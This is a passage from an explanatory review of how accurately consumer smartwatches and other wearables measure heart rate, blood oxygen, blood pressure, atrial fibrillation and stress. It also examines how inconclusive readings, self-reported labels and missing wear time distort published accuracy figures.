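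In its study of heart-rate accuracy, Apple (2026) also identifies interference from gripping tightly and tensing the forearm, as when cycling or lifting weights. The wrist may hardly move, so accelerometer data may do little to help the software detect the interference.

A loose strap lets the sensor slide and stray light in, while a very tight one squeezes blood out of the skin. Cold also reduces blood flow near the skin's surface by narrowing the vessels there, so the pulse signal shrinks while the noise stays the same. *Apple Watch 12 heart rate white paper* (2026), a critique by the running-technology blogger the5krunner, points out that warmth makes optical sensing easier and that one of Apple's five sites was in Malaysia. The others were in California and Texas, and the study took place in July and August. People who exercise outdoors in winter may not get the same accuracy.

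Melanin, the pigment in skin, and dark tattoo ink both absorb some of the sensor's light as it enters the skin and again as it leaves. For heart rate, this mainly weakens the signal and makes readings more variable, because a weak pulse signal still has the right rhythm.

A low sampling rate affects measurements of heart rate variability, the differences in timing from one beat to the next, much more than measurements of heart rate. At 25 readings a second, readings are 40 milliseconds apart. If the software simply takes the highest reading as the peak of a pulse, its timing error has a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds, and the interval between two peaks has an error of about 16 milliseconds. Over a minute of beats, that hardly affects the average rate. But someone whose intervals truly vary by 30 milliseconds would appear to vary by √(30² + 16²) = 34 milliseconds. Random timing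 error biases the measurement upward because it can only add to the measured variability. Sampling faster or fitting a curve through the readings reduces the problem.

*Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a 2026 review of reviews, cites a finding that the Apple Watch missed about 10% of beats when recording heart rate variability, though the reviewers still considered one common variability measure acceptable. the5krunner points out that Apple's new Readiness score depends on overnight heart rate variability, but Apple's accuracy study covered only heart rate in people who were awake.

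### Heart rate, by activity and device

Heart rate is what wearables measure best, and its errors are mostly scatter. The limits of agreement in recent work are:

| Device and setting | Limits of agreement (beats a minute) | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Watch 2, exercise | −10.3 to 8.7 | −0.8 | 4.8 |
| Pixel Watch 2, daily life | −6.6 to 7.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Apple Watch, pooled studies | −7.2 to 6.6 | −0.3 | 3.5 |

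The Pixel Watch 2 limits come from Walker and colleagues, who tested the watch during exercise in 229 people and during daily life in 27 people over more than 1,000 hours. The bias and standard deviation in those two rows are calculated from the limits. The Apple Watch row comes from *Apple Watch Heart Rate Accuracy* (Zych, 2026), a software company's summary of a University College Dublin review of 82 studies and 14 kinds of measurement. During exercise, a runner with a true heart rate of 150 could see readings from 140 to 159 on the Pixel Watch 2. That is accurate enough to pace a run, and because the bias is near zero, the average over the whole run would be closer to the true value.

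The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, can hide occasional large ones. If nine heart-rate readings are off by 1 beat per minute and a tenth is off by 31, the mean absolute error is 4, the same as if all ten were off by 4. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 9.8 in the first case and 4 in the second. A watch that occasionally mistakes the wearer's step rate for their heart rate can therefore look much worse on the root mean square error than on the mean absolute error.

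In a study Apple reported in September 2026, participants wore an Apple Watch Series 12 on one wrist and either a rival watch on the other or an Oura ring on a finger, with an electrocardiogram chest strap as the heart-rate reference. Of 1,460 people enrolled, 1,254 contributed data. They ran, cycled, lifted weights and did interval training for 15 to 20 minutes each, and also rested, worked at a desk, prepared food and walked. Across 159 comparisons by activity and measure, the Apple Watch was significantly more accurate in 139, and 18 showed no clear difference. The Pixel Watch 4 was more accurate in the remaining two, both at rest and by less than 0.5 beats a minute. It was also level with the Apple Watch on both error measures in cycling.

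That is a strong result for ranking the watches, from a much larger sample than usual. It is less useful for judging how wrong a watch will be, because Apple reports the differences between devices rather than the size of each one's error. Apple also designed, funded and analysed the study, although an outside research organisation ran the two sites that supplied 59% of the people analysed. Android Authority's *Apple's new Watch outpaces the Pixel Watch 4 for heart rate accuracy* (2026) notes that the study left out the newer Pixel Watch 5 and Galaxy Watch 9 because Apple chose from rivals available by June.

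A fifth of Apple's participants had skin of type V or VI, the two darkest on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, but Apple reports its results by activity, not skin tone. Apple also excluded anyone with a tattoo or large mole where a device would sit. Ajmal (2026) compared four wrist devices during cycling in 58 Hispanic adults with skin types III to V, and describes accuracy across skin tones and body types as still uncertain.

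Earbuds can also measure heart rate. The Next Web's *AirPods Pro 3 heart rate sensor nearly matches Apple Watch* reports a test in which Apple's earbuds had an average error of 1.67% against a chest strap, compared with 0.98% for the Apple Watch Series 11. At a heart rate of 150 beats per minute, that is a difference of about one beat per minute.

### Blood oxygen and skin tone

Pigment is a more serious problem for blood oxygen, because there it can cause bias. An oximeter measures the pulsing and the steady part of the returning light in red and in infrared, and calculates

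R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

The maker converts R into a percentage with a curve fitted to data from volunteers. A textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.6 gives 95%, and an error of 0.08 in R changes the result by two percentage points.

Dividing the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part does not fully cancel the effect of skin pigment, although in theory it should, since melanin dims both parts equally. One explanation is that the lamps emit a range of colours and melanin absorbs some more than others, so the light that reaches the blood differs slightly in colour from what the calibration curve assumes. This would bias every reading in the same direction.

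In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan compared hospital fingertip oximeters with arterial blood samples. Among patients whose oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed oxygen saturation below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

The FDA's guidance at the time, from 2013, asked makers to test at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin (or 15% of the group, if that was more). Two people are too few to reveal a bias of this size. If individuals' average errors differ by about 1.5 points, the mean of two people is uncertain by about ±2 points, which is as large as the bias itself. With 50 people, the uncertainty would be ±0.4 points. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 people and have makers both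 grade skin tone on a ten-shade scale and measure it with an instrument.

The draft covers oximeters sold for medical purposes. A watch that shows blood oxygen for wellness can instead fall under the January 2026 wellness policy, which has no such requirement.

For the Apple Watch, Zych reports a pooled bias of −0.04 percentage points and limits of agreement from −4.00 to 3.94. A reading of 93% could therefore correspond to a true value anywhere from 89% to 97%, so the wearer could be healthy or may need treatment. A near-zero pooled bias can also result from errors that cancel out across participants. If the watch read two points too high in 15% of participants and 0.35 points too low in everyone else, the pooled bias would be about zero.

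The choice of reference can hide errors in darker skin. *Accuracy of the Apple Watch Oxygen Saturation Measurement in Adults*, a 2023 review, included studies that used any kind of reference. In *Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices*, Khushhal, Mohamed and Elsayed (2025) compared the watch with a fingertip oximeter in 260 cardiac patients. Both devices shine light through the skin, so the comparison would miss any error in darker skin that they share. The abstract describes an ICC of 0.100 at rest as "excellent", almost certainly a misprint for 1.00.

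### Cuffless devices that repeat their calibration

Some cuffless blood pressure devices, such as WHOOP's and Samsung's, start from an ordinary cuff reading and estimate how much the pressure has changed since. Because most people's resting pressure changes little in a short time, a device can look accurate without measuring anything.

A device that ignores its sensor and repeats its cuff calibration value can still meet the ISO limits for a cuff. If each person's resting pressure varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, the difference between the calibration value and a later cuff reading has a standard deviation of 5 × √2 = 7.1 mmHg. This is below the ISO limit of 8 mmHg, and the average error is about zero. If pressures across the group have a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, the device's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) against the cuff is 324 / (324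 + 25) = 0.93, which is rated "excellent" even though all of the agreement comes from the cuff calibration.

A device without calibration can't do this. If it showed everyone the group average, its errors would have a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, and it would fail by a wide margin. The resting test is therefore demanding for a calibration-free device but almost uninformative for a calibrated one.

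To expose the trick, researchers have to make blood pressure change after calibration. The European Society of Hypertension built its 2023 protocol for cuffless devices around this, with six tests:

| Test | What researchers do | A device that repeats its calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Compare device and cuff at rest | Passes |
| Device position | Move the sensor above or below the heart, which changes local pressure by about 8 mmHg for every 10 cm | Passes, because its reading never moves |
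| Treatment | Measure before and after a change in medication | Fails |
| Awake and asleep | Compare the fall in pressure at night with a 24-hour cuff | Fails |
| Exercise | Raise the pressure with physical effort | Fails |
| Recalibration | Test again just before the next calibration is due | Fails if pressure has drifted since |

The treatment test comes closest to what a patient wants to know. Someone who calibrates a device at 150 mmHg and then starts a drug that lowers their blood pressure to 138 would still see readings of about 150, and might conclude that the drug had failed. If their blood pressure later rose instead, the device would not show the rise either.

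Good results on stored hospital data need the same scrutiny. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems*, a 2026 review, cites a PPG model by Liu and colleagues with mean absolute errors of 3.47 mmHg systolic and 2.81 mmHg diastolic on a hospital dataset, within the limits of the American standard for cuffs. The review still describes cuffless blood pressure measurement as an unsolved problem for consumer devices. In any such dataset, if recordings from one patient appear in both the training and the test data, a model can learn to identify the patient and predict their usual pressure, which has the same effect as calibrating it for that patient.

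### Recordings that give no answer

Most watches can decline to answer. An electrocardiogram app may label a 30-second tracing "inconclusive" or "noise", and this is sensible behaviour, since a guess from a bad recording could mislead. The trouble starts when researchers drop these recordings before calculating accuracy, because the hard cases leave with them. The effect on sensitivity is simple:

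sensitivity over everyone = sensitivity when the watch answers × share of people with the condition who get an answer

*Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* (2025) analysed the same Apple Watch recordings from 296 people at an Irish teaching hospital in three ways. Sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 96.1% with inconclusive results excluded and 78.1% with them counted as errors, which means that about 19% of the patients with atrial fibrillation got no clear answer the first time. When the researchers allowed up to three attempts, as someone at home might make, sensitivity was 92.2%.

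Other watches show the same pattern. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* gives both sets of figures for a Withings watch. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, a 2025 review, gives both sets for an Apple Watch in patients awaiting an electric shock to restore normal rhythm. The watch could not classify 27.9% of these patients' first recordings. *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* (2026) gives the counts for the Masimo W1, a watch made by a hospital-monitor company.

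| Watch | Unclear results dropped (sensitivity / specificity) | All results counted | Repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, Irish hospital | 96.1% / 97.9% | 78.1% / 81.0% | 92.2% / 91.0% |
| Apple Watch Series 6, before heart shock | – | 66.2% / 73.4% | 94.6% / 100% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 96.3% / 100% | 77.0% / 96.5% | – |
| Masimo W1 | 99.3% / 100% | 89.7% / 99.4% | – |

The Masimo watch detected atrial fibrillation in 148 of the 165 people who had it, missed one and left 16 unclassified. Its sensitivity was 99.3% (148/149) without the unclassified people and 89.7% (148/165) with them. Before this count, the researchers had removed six people whose recordings the watch labelled as noise and 14 whose heart rates were outside its working range.

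The best of the three ways of counting depends on the purpose. For a person who can sit down and try again, the figures with repeats are the fairest. For a single check during a clinic visit, counting unclear results as errors is closer to the truth. Dropping unclear results shows only how far to trust the watch once it has given an answer, which is still useful if the share of unclear results is reported alongside.

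An unclassified result can itself be evidence of atrial fibrillation. The Masimo watch left 9.7% of people with atrial fibrillation unclassified but only 0.6% of people with a normal rhythm, a likelihood ratio of about 16. The ratio is very uncertain because the 0.6% represents a single person, but a higher rate in atrial fibrillation makes sense, since an irregular rhythm is harder to classify than a steady one. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (2026) also supports this. In patients treated for atrial fibrillation, the Apple Watch failed to classify 342 of 1,093 tracings (31%) as either normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation. It labelled 119 of the 342 "high heart rate", and experts found atrial fibrillation in 68 of those, so a patient in this group who dismissed the label would have been wrong more often than right. The 31% is probably too high for ordinary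 use, because patients were more likely to send in worrying tracings than normal ones.

Pooled estimates of accuracy vary. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) examined both whether tracings were readable and whether the watch read them correctly. It found a pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 94% for the watches' own algorithms. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* quotes another pooled analysis, of 11 Apple Watch studies, with a sensitivity of 94.8% and specificity of 95%. The University College Dublin review that Zych summarises reports 79% and 91%. Differences in how studies treat unclear tracings probably explain part of this variation, along with differences in devices and patients.

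*From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reports that results vary widely among the studies behind the 86% figure. I², the share of variation between studies that chance doesn't explain, was 93% for sensitivity and 96% for specificity. The pooled figure is an average over very different situations, so no individual watch owner should expect it. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) found that larger studies reported higher accuracy.

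Individual studies often disclose that they excluded poor recordings. *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2025) excluded poor-quality tracings and acknowledges that this may have made the results look better. Staff in that study also corrected participants who used the devices incorrectly. Withings reported a sensitivity of 98% for detecting atrial fibrillation, but according to *Feasibility and reliability of a smartwatch to detect atrial fibrillation* (2026), the company had excluded about 20% of recordings as inconclusive.

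Better software can interpret some of these recordings. In the Irish study, a neural network that reanalyzed the Apple Watch tracings cut the number of inconclusive results by 92% and reached a sensitivity of 98.4% with every recording counted. The listed funders include PulseAI, a company that makes such software, so the result needs independent replication.

In the study of patients awaiting a heart shock, having physicians read the tracings reduced the share that could not be classified from 27.9% to 1.6%. Results in general practice may be worse. *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) tested 196 primary care doctors, who recognised 74.2% of the tracings that showed atrial fibrillation. Their odds of misreading a tracing were 32 times as high when the watch's automatic reading was wrong.

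When PPG runs in the background, the software discards poor recordings without showing the wearer an "inconclusive" label. *Validation of PPG-based smartwatch algorithm for atrial fibrillation burden monitoring* compared a watch with an electrocardiogram patch over about 20 hours per person, in 30-second pieces. The quality filter accepted 96% of the patch's recordings but only 62.5% of the watch's. On individual pieces the watch had a sensitivity of 92.0% and a specificity of 96.4%, but those figures exclude the seven or eight hours per person that were discarded. The watch would have missed any episode of atrial fibrillation that fell entirely within those hours. The discarded hours are probably mostly active ones, since motion is the main cause of bad signals. If so, a watch could systematically miss episodes brought on by exercise.

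The same study estimated atrial fibrillation burden, the share of time a person spends in the abnormal rhythm. The watch and patch estimates had a correlation of 0.999, but their limits of agreement ran from −5.3 to 4.7 percentage points. An error of five points hardly matters for someone in atrial fibrillation half the time, but for someone whose true burden is 2%, it could more than triple the estimate or reduce it to zero.

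Silent filtering could also affect comparisons between watches. the5krunner asks whether the Apple Watch dropped low-confidence heart rates that rival devices recorded. Apple matched each reading a device produced with the nearest reading from the chest strap, so a reading that a watch never produced would not count against it. If 80 of a watch's 100 readings had errors of about 2 beats a minute and the other 20, taken during hard movement, had errors of about 12, its root mean square error would be 5.7 beats a minute. If the watch suppressed those 20 readings, the error would fall to 2. Apple could answer the question by publishing how many readings each device gave in each activity.

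## Self-reported data as labels and inputs

Wearable studies often depend on information that participants report themselves, such as whether a doctor has diagnosed them with high blood pressure, how stressed they feel, or a reading they copy from a cuff into an app. These reports are inexpensive to collect, and for some questions they are the only possible source.

### Where self-reports enter

Researchers can use self-reports as labels to train or test a model. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on hourly summaries of steps, heart rate, walking speed and similar measures from about 162,000 Apple Watch and iPhone users. They tested it on 57 tasks, including identifying people with a past diagnosis of hypertension. Many of the labels came from surveys, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be wrong. For diabetes they used a laboratory test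 of average blood glucose instead. The reliability of survey labels depends on what participants can know about their own health. Someone who reports a pregnancy is usually right, but someone with hypertension may have no reason to suspect it.

Models can also use self-reported data as an input alongside the sensor signal. Apple's hypertension feature relies on users to state correctly that they have no diagnosis, and Google's research model uses the wearer's height. Errors in typed-in cuff readings can do more damage. If someone calibrating a watch enters 138 when the cuff showed 144, every reading until the next calibration is based on a value that is 6 mmHg too low.

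Some inputs reveal the label that the model is meant to predict. For example, a model given a list of medications can identify most people with treated hypertension. It would score very well in a study but be of no use to someone who doesn't know they have the condition.

Finally, wearers may report back after an alert. A reply of "I feel fine" can't be used to check a hypertension alert, because the condition rarely causes symptoms, so wearers need to report cuff readings instead. Only people who got an alert can reply to one, so the data would leave out people like the 344 whom Apple's feature missed in its main study, and a company that relied on replies could not estimate sensitivity. It could also overestimate how often alerts are correct. In Apple's study, 241 people got a correct alert and 99 got a false one. Suppose 80% of the first group replied but only 40% of the second, because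 normal readings gave them little reason to report back. About 83% of the replies would then confirm the alert, although only 71% of the alerts were correct.

### Validated questionnaires and single questions

A validated questionnaire has fixed wording and scoring, and researchers have compared its scores with a better measurement. For example, the PHQ-9 is a nine-question form for depression. Its developers compared it with interviews by mental health professionals and found that a score of 10 or more had 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity for major depression. Anyone who uses the form as a label can allow for those errors. A question written for an app, such as "Do you have high blood pressure?", has no known error rates, and a developer who treats the answers as the truth assumes they are zero.

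*A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* ranks patients' reports below professionals' observations partly because a patient can give only one report for each moment, while several professionals can often judge the same event. Under the framework, a report can serve as a reference only for whether something happened, how often or for how long, and there should be peer-reviewed evidence on the diary or form.

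Many good questionnaires can't be compared directly with sensor measurements. For example, an eczema questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, however well validated, has no direct equivalent to a sensor's count of scratching events per hour.

### People who do not know they are ill

The largest error in self-reported hypertension comes from people with undiagnosed hypertension, who sincerely report that they don't have it.

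Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 people, 400 of whom have hypertension. Half of those 400 know it, and 2% of the other 600 wrongly believe they have it, so self-report has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. The model's true sensitivity is 70% and its true specificity is 90%.

| | Report hypertension | Report none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 200 | 200 | 400 |
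| Don't have it | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Model flags | 140 + 1 = 141 | 140 + 59 = 199 | 340 |

Measured against the self-reports, the model has a specificity of about 75%, leaving 589 of 788 "healthy" people unflagged. Its positive predictive value appears to be 41%, but the true value is 82%, because 140 of the 199 apparent false alarms are people with undiagnosed hypertension, whom the alerts are meant to find. Retraining the model to remove these apparent false alarms would make it more likely to miss people with undiagnosed hypertension.

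This calculation assumes that the model detects diagnosed and undiagnosed hypertension equally well, which is doubtful for a model trained on self-reports. People with a diagnosis often take drugs that change the signal. Beta blockers, for example, slow the heart. Erturk and colleagues' model was better at recognising people who took them than a model based on PPG recordings, probably because it had heart rate data from the whole day. A model can therefore learn to detect treatment. Compare the model above with one that finds 80% of diagnosed people but only 40% of undiagnosed people, with the same true specificity:

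| | Equally good at both | Better at diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed people found | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Undiagnosed people found | 140 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 76% |
| Apparent specificity | 75% | 82% |

The second model looks better on both measures but finds far fewer of the people who need it, so a company that used self-reports to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one.

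The 50% in this example is realistic. Researchers in several countries have compared what people report with their measured blood pressure. The Indian figures below come from *The impact of using self-report versus objective measures of cardiometabolic conditions*, the Chinese figures, for 13,071 people, from *Agreement between self-reported and objectively measured hypertension diagnosis and control*, and the Saudi figures from *Prevalence and risk factors of hypertension in Saudi Arabia*. *Measured and self-reported hypertension among women of reproductive age, Gambia, Kenya, Mozambique* covers 1,825 women. The American figures, from *Validation of self-reported hypertension in young adults*, use medical records as the reference instead.

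| Group | Sensitivity of self-report | Specificity of self-report |
|---|---|---|
| India, older adults | 51.4% | 92.2% |
| China, middle-aged and older adults | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| Saudi Arabia, adults | 34.8% | 95.9% |
| Gambia, Kenya and Mozambique, women | Below 45% | Above 89% |
| United States, young adults (against records) | 100% | 75% |

The American sensitivity is perfect because the reference is the medical record. Someone whom no doctor has diagnosed counts as healthy in both the record and their own report, so the comparison can't reveal undiagnosed cases. The other surveys may count people with treated hypertension as healthy. In Saudi Arabia, 4.1% of people with normal readings reported a past diagnosis, and treatment may explain some of those readings.

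These differences can change a model's published results. At 40% prevalence, the model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would appear to have 79% specificity if participants reported as accurately as those in China, and 71% if they reported as accurately as those in Saudi Arabia.

The accuracy of self-reports also varies within a country. In India, self-reports were more sensitive among women, people in towns and people with more education. In China, they agreed better with measurements among people who had routine check-ups. A company that used self-reports to compare its model's accuracy in towns and villages could therefore find a gap caused by differences in access to doctors rather than by the model.

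### Forgetting, pleasing and rounding

Self-reports about the past depend on memory, and people remember some things better than others. Tsanas, Steffan and colleagues (2026), in *Interrelations of work with health and wellbeing*, followed workers over 50 for a year with questionnaires and a wrist sensor. One participant reported sleeping badly and for too few hours, but the sensor showed a normal sleep duration with long awakenings on many nights. The participant was probably wrong about the hours but right about the poor sleep, so the report would make a poor label for sleep duration and a reasonable one for sleep quality.

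People may also change their answers to match what they think a doctor wants to hear. A blood pressure cuff that stores its readings makes this easy to test. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* describes how Nordmann and colleagues asked 54 patients at a hypertension clinic to write down their blood pressure twice a day for 30 days. The patients knew that the monitor stored readings, but not that anyone would compare them with their notes. A note counted as correct if it was within 15 minutes and 3 mmHg of a stored reading.

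Errors in such notes tend to make high blood pressure look normal. AAFP reports that patients misreported 20.9% of their high diastolic readings, but recorded only 3.8% of their normal ones as 90 mmHg or more. At these rates, if half of a patient's readings were high, the notes would show only about 41% as high. Patients invented readings more often than they omitted them, so a complete diary may still be inaccurate. These findings date from around 2000.

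Some patients report their home blood pressure readings accurately. *Home and Office Blood Pressure Monitoring in Renal Transplant Recipients* found no difference between the readings patients reported and those in the device's memory, and no invented readings. People with a transplanted kidney have a strong reason to keep accurate records, which may explain the result.

Rounding is a milder error, and trained staff do it too. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* analysed about 1.5 million systolic readings from 11 clinics. When nursing assistants took readings by hand, 32.8% ended in 0, compared with the 20% expected from rounding to an even digit. After the clinics switched to automated cuffs, 12.4% did, compared with an expected 10%. *Examining the effectiveness of telemonitoring with routinely acquired blood pressure data* describes widespread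 evidence of the same rounding among patients who send in home readings by hand.

The effect of rounding depends on how researchers use the readings. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten records 126 mmHg as 130, so for a single reading the effective threshold for hypertension falls from 130 to 125. Over 60 readings in a month, the errors from rounding up and down mostly cancel. Errors from avoiding a threshold don't cancel, because they tend to go in the same direction. In the clinic data, 138 mmHg was more common than expected, and it lies just below 140, a traditional limit for treatment.

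### Glucose logs and automatic transfer

Blood glucose logs have similar problems. *The influence of demographic, social-educational determinants and diabetes management* checked the logbooks of 153 people with type 1 diabetes against the memory of their glucose meters and found disagreements for 112 of them. Patients whose records agreed had lower average blood glucose, but they also followed their diet more closely, so accurate logging may be a sign of careful self-management rather than a cause of better control. In a Rwandan trial, *Feasibility and effectiveness of self-monitoring of blood glucose among insulin-dependent patients*, 55.3% of logbook readings matched the meter on date, glucose level and time (within an hour).

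A model trained on self-reported glucose logs would learn from people who log well, who tend to have better glucose control. Its errors would probably be worst for patients with the most dangerous glucose levels.

Having the device send its readings automatically can reduce errors, but it excludes some people. *Improving Blood Pressure Control Using Digital Communication Methods in Serbia*, a study in which patients typed their readings into an app, acknowledges that a Bluetooth cuff would have reduced errors. In interviews for *English- and Spanish-Speaking Patient Preferences on Home Blood Pressure Monitors*, half of the participants were familiar with Bluetooth, and nearly all the others needed staff help to pair the cuff.

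Automatic transfer can also miss information that only the patient has. *Comparing the Efficacy of a Mobile Phone-Based Blood Glucose Management System*, a trial in women with diabetes during pregnancy, used paper diaries for its control group even though the women's meters stored every reading. It did so because the meters could not record whether a reading came before or after a meal, and the time of day was a poor substitute. It is probably best to transfer readings automatically and have patients add context such as meal timing.

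### Stress and mood, rated in the moment

In ecological momentary assessment, researchers ask people several times a day how they feel at that moment, to avoid relying on memory. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 245 adults with depression, who wore an Apple Watch. During three eight-day periods, a phone app prompted them five times a day to answer 15 questions, such as "How stressed do you feel right now?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". They had 30 minutes to respond to each prompt.

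The researchers trained models on 195 participants and tested them on the other 50. On the same ranking score as the fall-prediction studies, where 0.5 is chance, the models reached 0.554 for stress, 0.573 for sadness and only 0.508 for happiness. The models beat chance on 12 of the 15 questions, so the signal is real, but it is far too weak to determine how one person feels.

Part of the weakness comes from the labels. The researchers counted every answer above "not at all" as stressed or sad, so "slightly" sad and "extremely" sad had the same label. When they kept only the two extreme answers, the score for sadness rose to 0.710. That task is much easier, though, because it leaves out the states between the extremes, where people spend much of their time.

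Studies use different cutoffs to label self-reported stress. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed 34 studies and found that some set the cutoff at a fixed point on a 5-point or 100-point scale, while others used each participant's own average. With a personal average as the cutoff, even a very calm person is labeled stressed about half the time. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy at detecting stress while detecting different things.

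The way researchers split the data can also inflate accuracy. As with blood pressure, a model tested on the same people it was trained on can predict what is usual for each of them. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students for up to a year, using phone sensors and a daily rating of mood and stress. With the same students in both training and testing, the models explained 14% to 38% of the variation in ratings. On students excluded from training, they explained between −11% and 1%, where a negative figure means that predicting the average rating every time would have been more accurate. A model given only each student's identity, with no behavioural data, explained 17% to 50%.

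Sharma and colleagues found possible leakage of this kind in 13 of the 28 studies where it could occur. One of those 13 reported 100% accuracy from ten people observed for one day. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a 2026 review of stress measurement in students, reports that most studies had small, uniform samples and that many used laboratory recordings.

Personal models may help, because people differ in how their behaviour relates to their mood. But *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study from 2026, found that predictions from phone and wearable data improved on a simple personal baseline for only some participants.

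### When the watch and the wearer disagree

The low scores above could mean that the ratings are noisy, that the sensors miss something, or that the two measure different things. The largest of these studies points to the last explanation, at least for stress. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues gave Dutch university students a Garmin watch for 85 days. They asked the students four times a day how stressed and tired they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7, and each morning how well they had slept.

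| Student's rating | Watch's measure | Change in the watch's measure per point of rating | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "Body battery", 0 to 100 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | About 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

A standardised effect works roughly like a correlation, so 0.026 means that the watch's stress score was almost unrelated to the students' own ratings. The score varied far more with time of day than with how students felt, and was nearly 19 points higher at midday than in the morning.

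Noise alone can't explain so weak a link. Random errors limit the correlation between two measures to

largest possible correlation = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If only half of the variation in each measure were real, the limit on their observed correlation would be 0.5, and an observed 0.026 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.05, which is still close to zero.

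Siepe and colleagues suggest several reasons. The watch infers stress from movement, heart rate and heart rate variability, but excitement also raises heart rate. Garmin's algorithm is secret, and more than half of its scores fell in the 0 to 25 band that Garmin calls a resting state, with many at exactly 25. The students' answers may also have contributed, since most were near the bottom of the scale and a single question can't cover everything people mean by stress. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that Garmin's score followed the heart measurements well but was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt, and that heart rate alone predicted this better.

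For pain, fatigue and mood, researchers want to measure what the person reports. If a watch shows low stress while its wearer feels overwhelmed, the stress score is wrong about the feeling, though the watch's heart measurements may be accurate. A researcher quoted by Universiteit Leiden (2025) goes further and argues that "there's no such thing as objective data", because sensors have measurement errors and gaps too. That overstates the case for hypertension, which a cuff can detect even when the person can't feel it, but the caution is fair for stress scores.

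A sensor that replaces the patient's report can miss the outcome that matters. *Trajectories and associations between wearable-derived mobility, patient-reported outcomes, clinical measures* (Hickey, Lambe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 152 people after knee replacement in which changes in patients' own scores correlated only weakly (0.2 to 0.3) with changes in measures such as step count. A step counter would not detect that the operation had succeeded for someone who walks no further than before but is no longer in pain.

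### Making self-reports more accurate

Averaging the answers to repeated prompts reduces random errors, as it does with sensor readings, but it doesn't correct for a participant who always answers "fine". Answering prompts also takes effort, and in the study by Tsanas and colleagues most participants answered fewer of the weekly questionnaires after about three months. Akre-Bhide and colleagues discarded sessions that lasted less than 10 seconds or more than five minutes, reasonably assuming that people who finish in under 10 seconds aren't reading the questions. This removed only 1.9% of sessions.

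Validated scales and medical records address other errors in self-reported data. In their knee replacement study, which is still recruiting, Hickey and colleagues ask participants to rate pain, stiffness, fatigue and sleep quality from 0 to 10 every Saturday, and to complete a validated knee questionnaire every 30 days. They check age, weight and similar details against the hospital record, and take earlier illnesses and complications directly from it. Records correct for participants' forgetting, but they omit undiagnosed hypertension.

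Only measurement can show how well the model finds undiagnosed hypertension, but researchers don't need to measure everyone. In the example of 1,000 people, the model flagged 199 who reported no hypertension, and cuff checks would show that 140 of them have it. Another 589 people reported no hypertension and were not flagged, and 60 of them, about one in ten, have it. Checking a random 200 of these 589 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Together, the two groups would require about 400 cuff checks instead of 1,000.

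## Irregular wear and missing data

When a participant isn't wearing the watch, the pulse data for that period cannot be recovered. Every home study has gaps like this, and researchers need rules for handling them before they can calculate a model's accuracy.

Wear time is the number of hours or days in which a participant wore the device and it recorded usable data, so recordings that the software rejects for noise don't count. A valid day is one with enough wear time for its data to be used. Participants drop out when they permanently stop taking part before the study ends. The analysis set is the participants whose data were complete enough to include in the result.

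Studies differ widely in what they count as a valid day. Tsanas and colleagues required at least 20 hours of wear in their year-long study of workers over 50. Barua, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Accelerometer Use in Older Adults Undergoing mHealth Cardiac Rehabilitation*, counted any day on which the wristband recorded at least 100 steps. Someone who wore a band only from breakfast until bedtime would have no valid days under the first rule, but every day with at least 100 recorded steps would count under the second.

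Barua and colleagues acknowledge that the 100-step rule can count a day as unworn when a patient wore the band all day but stayed in bed and took fewer than 100 steps. In a study of heart disease, those may be some of the most important days.

### Why the data are missing

Statisticians sort missing data by cause, because the cause determines whether a gap distorts the result or only makes it less precise. Their terms are confusing because data "missing at random" are not missing at random in the ordinary sense.

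| Name | What the gap depends on | Example at home | Effect on the result |
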